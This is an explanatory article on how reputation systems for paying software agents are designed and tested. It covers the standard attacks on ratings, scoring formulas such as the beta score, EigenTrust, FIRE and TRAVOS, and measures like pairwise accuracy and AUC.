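# Reputation Systems for Software Agents: How They Are Designed and Tested

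## What a reputation system does among software agents

A reputation system collects evidence about how members of a market or network have behaved, turns it into scores, and shows the scores to others choosing whom to deal with. Seller ratings on shopping sites are the best-known example. Software agents, programs that act for a person or firm with little supervision, need something similar once they start to buy from one another.

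Suppose an agent manages an orchard and must decide by evening whether to run the frost heaters. It needs a temperature forecast for its valley, and a forecasting agent it has never dealt with sells one. It can pay through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service inside an ordinary web request. According to Base's *Pay for services with x402*, the buying agent sends a request, the seller's server replies with a price and the status code 402, "Payment Required", and the buying agent resends the request with a signed payment attached. The orchard's agent therefore pays before it sees the forecast and can't check the forecast's accuracy until the next morning. Even a wrong forecast wouldn't prove that the seller was careless, because careful forecasters are sometimes wrong.

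A record of past sales could help buyers tell good forecasters from bad, since some own sensors in the valley and others resell a stale regional forecast. It could also keep a good forecaster honest. A seller able to run an expensive weather model can save money by sending a guess at the same price, but has less reason to do so if the guess will lose it customers. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes both effects among human traders. It also describes the economist George Akerlof's account of what happens without them, in which buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad offer less, good sellers leave, and the market shrinks.

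Informing choices and deterring cheating can require different designs. If the only goal is to inform, a designer can treat quality as a fixed trait and estimate it, so more history is better. Deterrence depends on how much a seller would lose by cheating in the next transaction. A long average deters poorly because one bad transaction among a thousand good ones barely changes it. Resnick and colleagues give the economic condition that a good reputation must earn its holder at least what it cost to build, and losing it must cost more than cheating brings in.

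### The five parts

Every reputation system has to settle how to identify agents, what evidence to use, how to combine that evidence into a score, who sees the score, and how agents act on it. A single operator can handle any of these tasks, or the participants can share the work. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) used a similar breakdown to compare designs for file-sharing and wireless networks.

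A reputation system first needs identities, because a rating has to attach to something. On eBay it attaches to an account that the company issues. At the time of Resnick's study, a user could register again but had to start over at zero. Where there is no central company, an identity is usually a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public one. *A Prototype for an Agent-based Secure Electronic Marketplace including Reputation Tracking Mechanisms*, by Padovan, Sackmann and colleagues, describes AVALANCHE, an early marketplace for software agents that worked this way. Signatures can prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is or how many other keys they have.

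Evidence may be a rating that a person types in, an agent's own log of whether a forecast arrived and how many degrees it was off, or a secondhand report. Designers also decide whether to count praise, complaints or both. If only praise counts, false complaints do no damage, but honest buyers can't warn anyone. eBay stores its ratings centrally and accepts them only from two users who have completed an auction together. In a distributed system, the statements are signed and can be passed between agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a marketplace issue signed credentials to a seller, for example to confirm completed sales. The seller keeps the credentials and presents them to a buyer, who checks the signature and relies on them only if the buyer trusts the marketplace. A seller who holds its own record can show only the flattering parts,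 so complaints need to be stored somewhere the seller doesn't control.

When Resnick wrote about eBay, it calculated a user's score by subtracting the number of distinct users who left negative feedback from the number who left positive feedback. Other formulas weight ratings by their age or by the rater's standing. eBay calculates scores on its own machines, while EigenTrust, a 2003 design for file-sharing networks, spreads the calculation over the peers, starting from each peer's opinions of those it has dealt with. A central calculation is easier to audit, but everyone must trust the operator, and if the operator fails, the scores are lost too. Spreading the calculation removes that dependence, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that a malicious peer can then tamper with the numbers during the calculation, even when every rating was honest.

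The system then has to deliver the score to the agents that need it. eBay showed the seller's net score on each auction page, where bidders saw it before they bid. A distributed network can keep copies of a score on several machines, so that an agent can query more than one and accept the majority answer. Some systems compute an agent's score separately for each viewer, starting from the agents that viewer already trusts.

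Each agent mostly decides for itself how to act on a score. The orchard's agent might take the top-ranked forecaster, refuse everyone below a threshold, or offer doubtful sellers less. In AVALANCHE, reputation affected both which partners an agent chose and how it bargained with them. Agents also need a rule for strangers, and Padovan and colleagues distinguish a bad reputation from no reputation. Refusing everyone without a score locks out honest newcomers during their cold start, the period when they have too little history to be scored, but accepting unscored agents also lets in cheats who have just changed names. A central authority can act on records too, and Tomašev and colleagues discuss regulators who revoke credentials or even outlaw deals with unregistered agents.

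Many designs mix the two approaches. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard live since January 2026, provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback and validation (independent checks of their work). Outside services do most of the scoring, as De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected in *ERC-8004*. Two services can therefore use the same feedback and rank the same agents differently.

### Trust, image and reputation

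Writers on this subject use "trust" and "reputation" loosely. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) follows a common convention in which trust is one actor's own view of another and may rest on private experience, while reputation is the collective opinion, which anyone can compute.

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci drew a finer distinction, between image and reputation, which Quattrociocchi and Conte (2011) summarise in *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments*. An agent's *image* of a seller is what the agent itself believes about the seller, while the seller's *reputation* is what people say about it. Their example is the sentence "Silvio is considered an honest person", which involves four roles: the evaluators who hold the opinion, Silvio as its target, the beneficiaries who have a use for it, and the gossipers who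 pass it on. A gossiper need not share the opinion. The sentence is true if people do consider Silvio honest, even if he is dishonest, so whoever repeats it takes no responsibility for his conduct. This makes reputation easy to pass along, so more information circulates than if agents reported only their own convictions, but some of it may be an opinion that most of them don't hold.

The orchard's agent may have bought eleven good forecasts from a seller and also heard that the seller is unreliable. Quattrociocchi and Conte object that most software models store direct experience and hearsay as one kind of evaluation. This risks double counting. If five agents hear of one bad night and each relays it as its own experience, a system that counts complaints will record five bad nights. The distinction matters much more in networks where agents ask one another for opinions than on sites such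 as eBay, where only actual buyers may leave ratings.

### The standard attacks

*Reusable Defense Components for Online Reputation Systems* points out that researchers have given similar attacks different names. The orchard's market is enough to illustrate the main attacks.

*Sybil identities* are multiple accounts that one party secretly runs, such as two hundred buyer accounts that all belong to the forecaster's owner. They do little harm by themselves and are mainly used to carry out other attacks. One is *ballot stuffing*, the use of false positive ratings to raise an ally's score. Each of the two hundred accounts buys a forecast from the owner's agent and rates it perfect. Requiring proof of purchase doesn't prevent this, because the purchases really happened. Hoffman and colleagues, who class this as a "self-promoting" attack, cite a file-sharing system called Maze in which observers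 saw the pattern. Members of such a ring trade almost exclusively with each other, which can help reveal them, but searching a large network for such groups is computationally hard (NP-complete), so detectors rely on heuristics.

*Bad-mouthing* is the reverse, in which accounts submit false bad ratings to lower a rival's score. The same accounts each buy one forecast from a competitor and report that it was six degrees off. Since honest forecasts do sometimes miss by six degrees, a single false report looks like a true one. If the designer makes scores react more strongly to bad ratings, cheats are penalized sooner, but colluding accounts can also do more damage to an honest seller's score.

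A forecaster that has received many complaints can drop its key and return under a new one. This is called *whitewashing*, and it works best where the score counts only complaints, because a newcomer then has the same clean record as a seller with years of good conduct.

In *build-up and cheat*, a forecaster sells accurate forecasts for a few cents through the mild months, uses its good score to get prepayment for the whole frost season, and then sends invented numbers. In their survey, Hoffman and colleagues call such agents "traitors". If old and new ratings count equally, the score stays high well after the cheating starts. Giving more weight to recent bad behaviour makes the score fall sooner, but Hoffman and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to drive out honest agents with false complaints when nothing checks those complaints.

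Attackers also combine these methods. In an oscillation attack, colluders split into two teams. One behaves well and vouches for the other, which cheats, and they swap roles when the cheating team's scores fall. Prost adds reputation trading, in which a cheat buys an established identity instead of building up a reputation. In 2009 Hoffman and colleagues found no existing system with defences against every attack on their list.

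### What eBay showed, and what changes for software

Human markets had already produced evidence that reputation scores affect sales and that traders adapt their behaviour to them. Resnick and colleagues worked with a postcard dealer whose eBay account had a net score above 2,000. The dealer made up matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot of each pair to sell under the established name and which under one of seven new names. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name (one-sided p = 0.044), which sold 63% of its lots against 56% for the new names. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the difference in log prices of −0.01 to 0.17. In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings made no detectable difference to the new accounts. Observational data on sellers' histories suggest that negative ratings have a larger effect.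 Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating, and that later negatives arrived 25% faster. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to quit, and just before quitting they drew more complaints than their lifetime average. That fits traders who exploit a reputation they no longer need, though a failing business would show the same pattern. In an earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortacsu also discussed sellers who return under a new identity, and others who "buy" a reputation by collecting favourable feedback as purchasers before they sell.

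Software makes nearly all of this cheaper. An owner can run a thousand copies of one program under a thousand names, or keep a well-rated name and swap in a cheaper program behind it. Prost notes that an identity is essentially free where it is just a public key. How much harm free identities do, and what it costs to make them more expensive, is a separate mathematical question. Payments have also become tiny. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the x402 Foundation's launch, an executive of the payments company Circle says an agent's payment costs a fraction of a cent and takes a few seconds. At a tenth of a cent per forecast, a thousand fake purchases move one dollar, which returns to the owner who sent it, minus fees. By comparison, the dealer in the eBay experiment listed lots at a median starting price of $9.99.

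Some of the changes help honest agents. On eBay, only about half of buyers left feedback, and they rated sellers negatively just 1% of the time, which suggests that a fair number were being polite or feared retaliation. A software agent can log every purchase and compare every forecast with the temperature measured that morning, using almost no resources.

How large this trade will become is uncertain. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* reports that websites on its network send bots and crawlers more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day, but most of these do not lead to payment, and the company complains that they are too often ignored. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sort possible agent economies by whether they are designed or grow unplanned, and by how freely trouble can pass between them and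 the human economy. Unless something changes, they expect an unplanned economy in which trouble passes easily in both directions. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to do a job nearby, and the second pays an online agent for advice on whether the price is fair. Such purchases can form a chain of several agents, and the person at the end sees only the last one. A rating of that agent alone will credit or blame the wrong party, so Tomašev and colleagues want credit for a result to be passed back along the chain.

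They hope that reputation, supported by suitable institutions, can make good standing worth more to an agent than what it could gain by deceit. They suggest countering Sybil identities with proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an account. That suits a scheme that gives each person one share of something. But in a market where one person may legitimately run fifty agents, somebody still has to decide how much those agents' ratings of each other should count.

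## How reputation scores are computed

The simplest way to weight ratings is to count them all equally and use the share that are good as the score. A forecaster with eight good ratings and two bad ones scores 0.8. Anyone can check the calculation, and a few false complaints barely change the score of a seller with a long record. But a seller with one good rating scores 1.0 and ranks above a seller with 98 good ratings out of 100, and a seller without ratings has no score. The average also doesn't protect against ballot stuffing. Two hundred fake good ratings from the forecaster's owner would raise its score from 0.8 to 0.99.

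### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat each sale as an event that turns out well with some unknown probability. Before the first sale, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After p good ratings and n bad ones, Bayes' rule gives a curve over the possible values, known as a beta distribution, and the score is the mean of that curve:

score = (p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

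The formula works as if every agent had started with one good and one bad rating, so eight good ratings and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer scores 0.5, a seller with one good sale scores 0.67, and the seller with 98 good ratings out of 100 scores 0.97. The seller with 100 ratings now ranks above the seller with one, as it should.

A score of 0.75 can also come from two good ratings and no bad ones, or from 299 good and 99 bad, which is far more evidence. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) measures how well the evidence supports a score by calculating the probability that the seller's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of it. With a margin of 0.1, that confidence is 0.34 for the seller with two ratings, 0.58 for the one with ten, and almost 1 for the one with 398. The orchard's agent might prepay the seller with 398 ratings for a whole frost season but buy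 only one cheap forecast from the seller with two.

The beta score improves the ranking of agents with short histories, but most attacks work as well as before. The owner's two hundred fake ratings still raise the forecaster's score from 0.75 to 0.99. They also raise the confidence in that score, because the formula treats each rating as an independent observation.

### Decay and starting values

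The beta model also assumes that an agent's behaviour never changes, which is why ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe it as static. An agent that builds up a good reputation in order to cheat later violates this assumption.

Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1, to reduce the weight of old ratings. Each time a rating arrives, the system multiplies its existing counts of good and bad ratings by λ, then adds the new rating. At λ = 1, old ratings keep their full weight, and at λ = 0, only the latest rating counts. Suppose a forecaster collects 100 good ratings and then starts inventing its numbers. Without forgetting, ten bad ratings lower its score only from 0.99 to 0.90, and it takes 101 to bring the score below 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad ratings and reaches 0.37 after ten.

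One drawback is that at λ = 0.9 the counts never add up to more than ten ratings' worth of evidence, so even a flawless seller can't score above 0.92. Another is that seven false complaints lower an honest seller's score as fast as seven true ones lower a cheat's.

*On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems* (Schlosser, Voss and Brückner, 2006) compared sixteen formulas and found the same trade-off. Keeping only the latest rating was the one approach that withstood agents who build up a good score and then cheat, even when they made up 80% of the population. But it failed once half the agents gave everyone bad ratings, while the plain average did not fail until 70% did. Neither the average nor a beta score with λ = 0.99, which has an effective memory of about a hundred ratings, protected against agents who cheat after building up a score.

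Their own proposal divides each rating by the square of its age, so the latest rating counts fully, the one before it counts a quarter, and the one before that a ninth. After a long run of good ratings the score is about 1.64, and one bad rating drops it to about −0.36. In their simulation, the formula withstood build-up and cheat, as well as indiscriminate bad raters making up as much as 60% of the population. The simulated attackers followed simple fixed rules and spread their harm evenly over everyone, so the percentages are more useful for comparing formulas than as safety margins.

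The forgetting factor acts only when a new rating arrives, so a seller that stops trading keeps its score. If scores fade with time instead, the designer has to choose what they fade towards. Fading to zero treats silence as failure. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReputationChain*, a design for supply chains, let scores drift towards a neutral 0.5, and more slowly for agents with more verified transactions:

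score after time t = 0.5 + (old score − 0.5) × exp(−γt / (1 + κV))

Here V is the agent's volume of verified transactions, γ sets the basic speed of the drift, and κ sets how strongly volume slows it. Over 30 simulated runs, slowing the drift with volume cut the share of honest newcomers who wrongly ended up with a low score from 36% under fixed-speed drift to 17%.

The default value, the score a new agent starts with, determines whether agents can gain by whitewashing. If newcomers start at 0.5, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.2 can raise it by taking a new name. Sporas, an older system in Schlosser's comparison, starts every agent at the bottom of its scale, so a new name never improves an agent's score. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they look the same as the worst cheats until they build a record.

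### Weighting by rater and by payment

So far, every rating has had the same weight, regardless of who gave it or how much they paid. Jøsang and Ismail optionally count a rating for a large purchase as more than one rating, and discount ratings according to the rater's own record. With this discount, a good rating from a rater with three good ratings and no bad ones counts as half a rating, while one from a rater with no record has no effect.

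Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, put these two weights at the centre of their design. They had earlier worked on a reputation system for SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services, and later named the method "weighted liquid rank". For each period, the basic formula is:

period score = Σ (rating × payment × rater's reputation) / Σ (payment × rater's reputation)

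Both sums run over everyone who rated the agent in that period. The rating measures how good the sale was, on a scale from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 if negative ratings are allowed. The payment is the value of the sale. The rater's reputation is its score at the end of the previous period, so no agent's new score depends on another's new score. Dividing by the total weight makes the result a weighted mean.

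Suppose a rater with reputation 0.9 pays a forecaster 10 and rates it 1, while a rater with reputation 0.1 pays 100 and rates it 0. Multiplying each rater's reputation by its payment gives weights of 9 and 10. The score is the weighted average of the ratings, (9 × 1 + 10 × 0) / (9 + 10) = 0.47. Weighting by reputation alone would have given 0.90, and weighting by payment alone 0.09. The less trusted rater has slightly more influence because it paid ten times as much.

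The system can use the logarithm of each payment instead, so that big spenders don't dominate. Kolonin and colleagues adopted this after finding that payments on Ethereum were too uneven to produce usable scores. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) uses log10(1 + value), which stays positive even for payments below one unit. Payments of 10 and 100 then have weights of 1.04 and 2.00, and the forecaster's score rises to 0.82.

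For the tiny payments that software agents make, the logarithm's effect depends on the currency unit. If the system counts in dollars, payments of $0.001 and $0.10, which differ a hundredfold, still differ about 95-fold in weight. If it counts in tenths of a cent, their weights differ only about sevenfold. The logarithm also gives a purchase more total weight when the buyer splits it. One payment of 100 has a weight of 2.0, but ten payments of 10 have a combined weight of 10.4. An optional setting in the 2019 version merges all of one buyer's ratings of the same seller within a period. This stops one account from gaining by splitting, but an owner can still gain by spreading the purchases over ten accounts.

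The full 2018 formula also takes into account endorsements, which are standing statements of trust that one agent makes about another, can later revoke, and may back with money. It can combine separate scores for aspects such as quality and timeliness into an overall score. The system can also keep scores by category, so that a good record in pizza delivery doesn't count towards stock prediction.

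#### Blending with the old score

The period score then has to be combined with the agent's history. In 2018 Kolonin and colleagues first divided each period score by the largest one in the community, and then took a mean weighted by time:

new score = (earlier time × old score + length of this period × scaled period score) / total time

A forecaster that has held a score of 0.8 for nine months might earn 0.47 in the tenth. If the best seller that month earned 0.95, the scaled period score is 0.50, and the new score is (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.77. After nine years, one such month would hardly change the score. This method is therefore as vulnerable to build-up and cheat as the plain average, so the 2018 paper suggests extra factors that make old reputation fade faster.

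The 2019 version replaces the agent's age with a fixed setting called conservatism, C, which is the share of the old score to keep. At C = 0.9 the example again gives 0.77, but now for a seller of any age. At C = 0.5 it gives 0.65. If an agent received no ratings in the period, its score moves towards a "decayed value" instead. If that value is 0 and C is 0.5, an idle seller's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after one period and to 0.2 after two, before any rescaling.

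#### What changed in 2019

The 2019 version also adds up rating × weight for each seller without dividing by that seller's total weight, then scales the totals to between 0 and 1, so the score depends partly on sales volume. Suppose one forecaster makes ten sales at a price of 10 with ratings of 0.9, and another makes a hundred sales at the same price with ratings of 0.6. Their weighted means are 0.9 and 0.6, but their totals are 90 and 600. If the larger total is scaled to 1, the better forecaster gets 0.15. The score may be a useful measure of a seller's importance in the market, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the seller's next forecast.

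Because ratings are added up, a rating of 0 leaves the seller's total unchanged, so neither a cheated buyer nor a lying rival can lower it. An optional setting called "downrating" turns ratings below 0.25 into negative numbers, which allows both honest and false complaints to reduce the total.

Finally, the 2019 version drops the weighting by rater. In the markets that Kolonin and colleagues had in mind, a tenth of the agents sell and the rest only buy. Nobody rates the buyers, so they have no reputation to use as a weight. Where agents both buy and sell, ratings could again be weighted by the rater's reputation, but the default value would then also set the weight of a new account's ratings. With a default of 0.5, two hundred new accounts have as much influence as a hundred raters with perfect scores. A default of 0 removes that influence, but everyone is new when the market opens, so nobody's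 ratings would count.

Payment weighting works best against attacks that rely on very cheap purchases. Two hundred fake purchases at a fraction of a cent each add little to a forecaster's score compared with a few real ones. Fake purchases at full price are still possible, and in Kolonin and colleagues' simulated markets, the protection depended on how much more honest buyers spent per purchase than fake buyers did. A wealthy rival can also lower a competitor's score by paying for its service and then giving it a bad rating.

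Iftekhar and colleagues discount repeated dealings instead. The first transaction between two agents counts fully and the c-th counts 1 / (1 + η(c − 1)), where η sets how steep the discount is. At η = 1, two hundred purchases by one account count about as much as one purchase each by six buyers. Two hundred accounts that buy once each escape this discount. For such cases the design adds a second weight, based on how sure the supply chain's administrators are of who is behind each identity, and relies on them to judge this correctly. Both weights reduce only praise, because colluders could otherwise use them to soften the effect of their own failures. This asymmetry would seem to favour bad-mouthing, which the paper doesn't test.

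### Transitive trust: EigenTrust

When raters' scores depend on one another, another option is to solve for all of them together. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina did this for file sharing, where some peers answered requests with fake files. They assumed that peers who supply good files are also likely to be honest about other peers.

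For every other agent, each agent first subtracts the number of bad experiences it has had with that agent from the number of good ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that its trust scores add up to 1. This prevents a dishonest agent from giving an ally an arbitrarily high score.

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, buy data from one another. A has made three more good purchases than bad ones from B, and one more from C, so it places 0.75 of its trust in B and 0.25 in C. B has had good experiences with A but more bad than good with C, so it places all its trust in A. C has had equally good experiences with A and B, so it places 0.5 in each.

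The designers also name some agents that they already trust, usually the first members of the network. Here A is the only pre-trusted agent. The algorithm then repeats one step:

new score = (1 − a) × Σ (rater's score × rater's trust in this agent) + a × (this agent's share of the pre-trust)

The constant a sets how much trust returns to the pre-trusted agents in each round. If a = 0.2 and all trust starts with A, the scores change as follows.

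| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Final | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

In round 1, A passes on 80% of its score, three quarters of that to B and one quarter to C, and receives 0.20 as the pre-trusted agent. The scores swing back and forth before settling. Each round multiplies the list of scores by a matrix that combines the trust values with the pre-trusted agent's share. The final scores are an eigenvector of that matrix, which explains the name EigenTrust. An agent's final score is also the share of time someone would spend there if they kept walking from agent to agent along the lines of trust and occasionally jumped back to a pre-trusted one. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

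The jumps are the defence against collusion. Suppose B and C now rate only each other. If A has had no good purchase from either, the algorithm assigns A's trust to the pre-trusted agents, which here means A itself. B and C then score zero, however highly they rate each other. But if B sells A a single good forecast, all of A's trust goes to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it back. The scores settle at 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.36 for C. In a larger network A would have honest partners too, so much less trust would reach the colluding ring, but one good rating from outside would still be enough to give it some.

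In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust worked well against peers that sent only fake files but less well against peers that also sent good ones. With 40% of peers in a ring that always sent fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose at random and about 10% with EigenTrust. About half of the remaining fakes came from honest peers' mistakes. When the ring's members sent good files half the time, the share of fake downloads under EigenTrust rose to 28%. In the most efficient attack, some members supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others who supplied only fake ones. With about 500 good uploads, this attack produced around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when every member mixed good and fake files.

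Bad-mouthing has little direct effect, because an agent can withhold trust but can't give a negative amount. This also means the formula doesn't distinguish a known cheat from a stranger, so whitewashing doesn't change a known cheat's score. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, downloaders picked a peer with zero trust 10% of the time to give newcomers a chance. An attacker can add thousands of Sybil identities to this group, send one fake file from each, and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose making identities harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that only people can solve. Other designs limit the damage by computing a maximum flow, which caps how much trust can pass from honest agents to fake ones.

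EigenTrust also needs agents to rate one another, and in Schlosser's comparison it failed once 30% of them gave no ratings. The version tested there had no pre-trusted agents, yet it withstood colluding groups of up to 80% of the population. Kamvar and colleagues, however, report that colluders gain heavily without pre-trusted peers. Their colluders always sent fake files, while Schlosser's dealt neutrally with outsiders when they couldn't find fellow colluders. A formula's resistance to collusion therefore depends a good deal on how the colluders behave.

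### Personal scores: REGRET, FIRE and TRAVOS

EigenTrust computes one score per agent for all buyers, but an agent may serve some buyers better than others. For example, a forecaster with sensors in one valley can be excellent there but useless to buyers in the next valley. Personal scores account for this by starting from the buyer's own experience with an agent and adding other agents' reports when that experience is limited.

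*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) takes the part that handles direct experience from REGRET, an earlier model by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra. Each rating runs from −1 to 1 and concerns one aspect of a sale, such as price, quality or delivery. The score is a weighted mean in which recent ratings count more. If the orchard's agent has rated a forecaster 1, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.75.

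FIRE calculates a reliability for this score by multiplying two numbers. The first grows with the number of ratings, up to a chosen limit. If the limit is ten ratings, three ratings give 0.3. The second falls as the ratings vary more, and here it is 0.875. The reliability is therefore about 0.26.

FIRE calculates up to four such scores for the same seller. One is based on the buyer's direct experience. Another, witness reputation, is based on reports the buyer collects by asking agents it knows, who answer or refer it to others. Role-based trust comes from rules that the buyer's owner writes, for example that ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise. Certified reputation comes from signed references that the seller presents. Even a new buyer that knows no other agents can use these references, but the seller chooses which to show.

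The overall score is a mean of the four scores, each weighted by its reliability and by an importance that the owner sets. If the orchard's owner makes direct experience twice as important as witnesses, and the witnesses' score is −0.2 with a reliability of 0.8, the overall score is 0.18. Here, many consistent reports have outweighed three good experiences, which is reasonable if the witnesses are honest but gives dishonest witnesses an opportunity for bad-mouthing.

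Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, where buyers using it earned about 40% more than buyers using Sporas. Quality declined with distance, so a buyer's own experience was more informative than other buyers' reports, which favors a personal score. The result supports separating a buyer's own experience from other buyers' reports. It doesn't show how FIRE handles false reports, because every agent in the test reported honestly, even though Huynh and colleagues list robustness against lying as a requirement for such models.

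In TRAVOS, the buyer calculates a beta score from its own purchases and asks witnesses only if its confidence in that score is too low. Each witness reports how many good and bad purchases it has made, and in the simplest version the buyer adds these to its own counts. A dishonest witness can distort the score by reporting huge numbers. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a record of about 540 good and 280 bad results gives a score of 0.66, and a single report of 5,000 good and 5,000 bad results lowers it to 0.51.

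TRAVOS checks how well each witness's earlier reports predicted what the buyer later experienced. It sorts reports into five bands by the score they imply. For example, a report of 700 good purchases and 300 bad ones falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer looks up all its past dealings with sellers that followed a report from this witness in the same band. If seven of ten such dealings went well, the formula gives a probability of 0.54 that the witness is accurate. If only three went well, the probability is 0.03. The lower the probability, the less weight TRAVOS gives the report. The 1,000 reported purchases count as about nine when the probability is 0.54 and as less than a fifth of one purchase when it is 0.03.

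In tests of TRAVOS, a buyer with 20 witnesses estimated the quality of 101 sellers. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS made errors no larger than those of a beta system that discards reports far from the average, and it improved as the buyer learned which witnesses to believe. Its advantage comes from judging each witness separately, which requires experience with each one but not an honest majority. When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had only ten past dealings with each, asking them temporarily left the buyer worse off than relying on its own purchases. This effect disappeared with 20 past dealings. When every witness lied, both systems did worse than a buyer who assumed a quality of 0.5 for every seller.

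A witness with no history is harder to handle. In TRAVOS its accuracy starts at 0.2, the width of one band, so its reports still count a little. By the TRAVOS formulas, 200 new accounts that each claim 1,000 perfect purchases would raise an unknown seller's score from 0.5 to 0.73, with as much apparent evidence as about 300 real purchases. *Social Reputation* (Hahn, Fley and colleagues, 2007) sets a witness's starting credibility by how much it could gain from lying: 0.8 for "journalist" agents who take no part in the market, 0.7 for colleagues and 0.6 for competing providers. But its agents treat anyone above 0.55 as truthful, so a buyer believes even a competitor until it catches that competitor lying.

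Teacy and colleagues assume that sellers and witnesses do not change their behaviour over time. A seller can therefore still build up a good reputation and then cheat, and a witness can report accurately about small matters to be believed about a large one. Whitewashing also remains possible. False ratings cannot alter the part of a personal score based on the buyer's own purchases, so an attacker can improve that part only by providing real service.

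### Who computes and stores the scores

Kolonin and colleagues' 2018 paper describes three arrangements for who calculates the scores. In a centralized system, the community appoints one agency to calculate every score. In a decentralized system, the community trusts several agencies, which either agree on a common set of scores or publish their own independently. The outside scoring services around ERC-8004 resemble agencies that publish independently. In a distributed system, every member takes part in the calculation, and members either agree on common scores or each keep a personal view.

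When agencies must agree on scores, each submits its full list every cycle. A list becomes valid once enough identical copies have arrived. If lists differ, the system alerts its administrators, but the list with the most support can still become valid if it has the required minimum. If no list reaches that minimum in time, the scores stay the same. Because the lists must be identical, a difference in how two machines round a number could cause a dispute. For a similar reason, Iftekhar and colleagues run their formula outside the blockchain and store only the evidence and the result on it. The blockchain can check that a score is within bounds and comes from an authorized service, but not that it is correct. Any member who doubts a score can recalculate it from the stored evidence.

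In EigenTrust, peers calculate each other's reputation scores but never their own. A hash function assigns several peers to calculate each score by turning the scored peer's identifier into an effectively random position in the network, so peers can't choose whose scores they calculate. If the assigned peers' results differ, a majority vote decides the score. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group with more than 40% of the network could still influence the results, and an attacker with enough Sybil identities could reach that share.

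The 2018 paper also leaves open when scores should be updated. Recalculating from the full history is slow, but it allows the system to correct or remove old ratings, for example after someone exposes a ring of fake buyers. Updating after every transaction keeps scores current but is difficult to coordinate across many machines. Updating once a day or once a month takes less work, but it lets a cheat keep selling under its old score until the next update. An agency can recompute scores whenever someone asks, save them locally, or share one copy across the network. If it saves only the latest scores and discards the ratings behind them, it can no longer undo the effect of a false rating.

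## What a test should measure

The two main purposes of a reputation system are to rank agents by quality and to protect honest agents from cheats. A system can do one well and the other badly, so a test has to measure them separately.

Suppose four honest forecasters and one scammer all charge the same price. The tester knows the ground truth, including that the scammer's forecasts are worthless, and compares two reputation systems.

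| Seller | True quality | Score in System A | Score in System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Honest 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Honest 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Honest 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Scammer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

System A ranks all five sellers correctly. But if buyers spread their purchases in proportion to the scores, the scammer, with 0.5 of the total score of 3.5, receives 14% of purchases. System B's scores don't distinguish the best honest forecaster from the worst, but the scammer sells nothing.

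### Ranking accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order, with ties counting half. Five sellers form ten pairs. System A orders all ten correctly and gets 1.0. System B correctly orders the four pairs that include the scammer and ties on the other six, so it gets (4 + 6 × ½) / 10 = 0.7. Random scores would average 0.5.

A closely related measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, a study of ratings based on payment records, calculate it by comparing the right seller for a buyer with another seller drawn at random from that buyer's list:

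AUC = P(right seller has the higher score) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

In a live market, nobody knows the true quality of every seller, so Ramji and colleagues define the right seller as the first new seller the buyer later paid. Their AUC therefore measures how well ratings predict purchases. If a buyer later pays a scammer, ratings that ranked the scammer first count as correct.

They also use P@k, the share of cases in which the right seller is among the first k on the list. P@1 is the strictest version, because the right seller must come first. If the right seller is the one with the highest quality, System A's P@1 is 1. System B has a four-way tie for first place, so if it breaks ties at random, its P@1 is 0.25.

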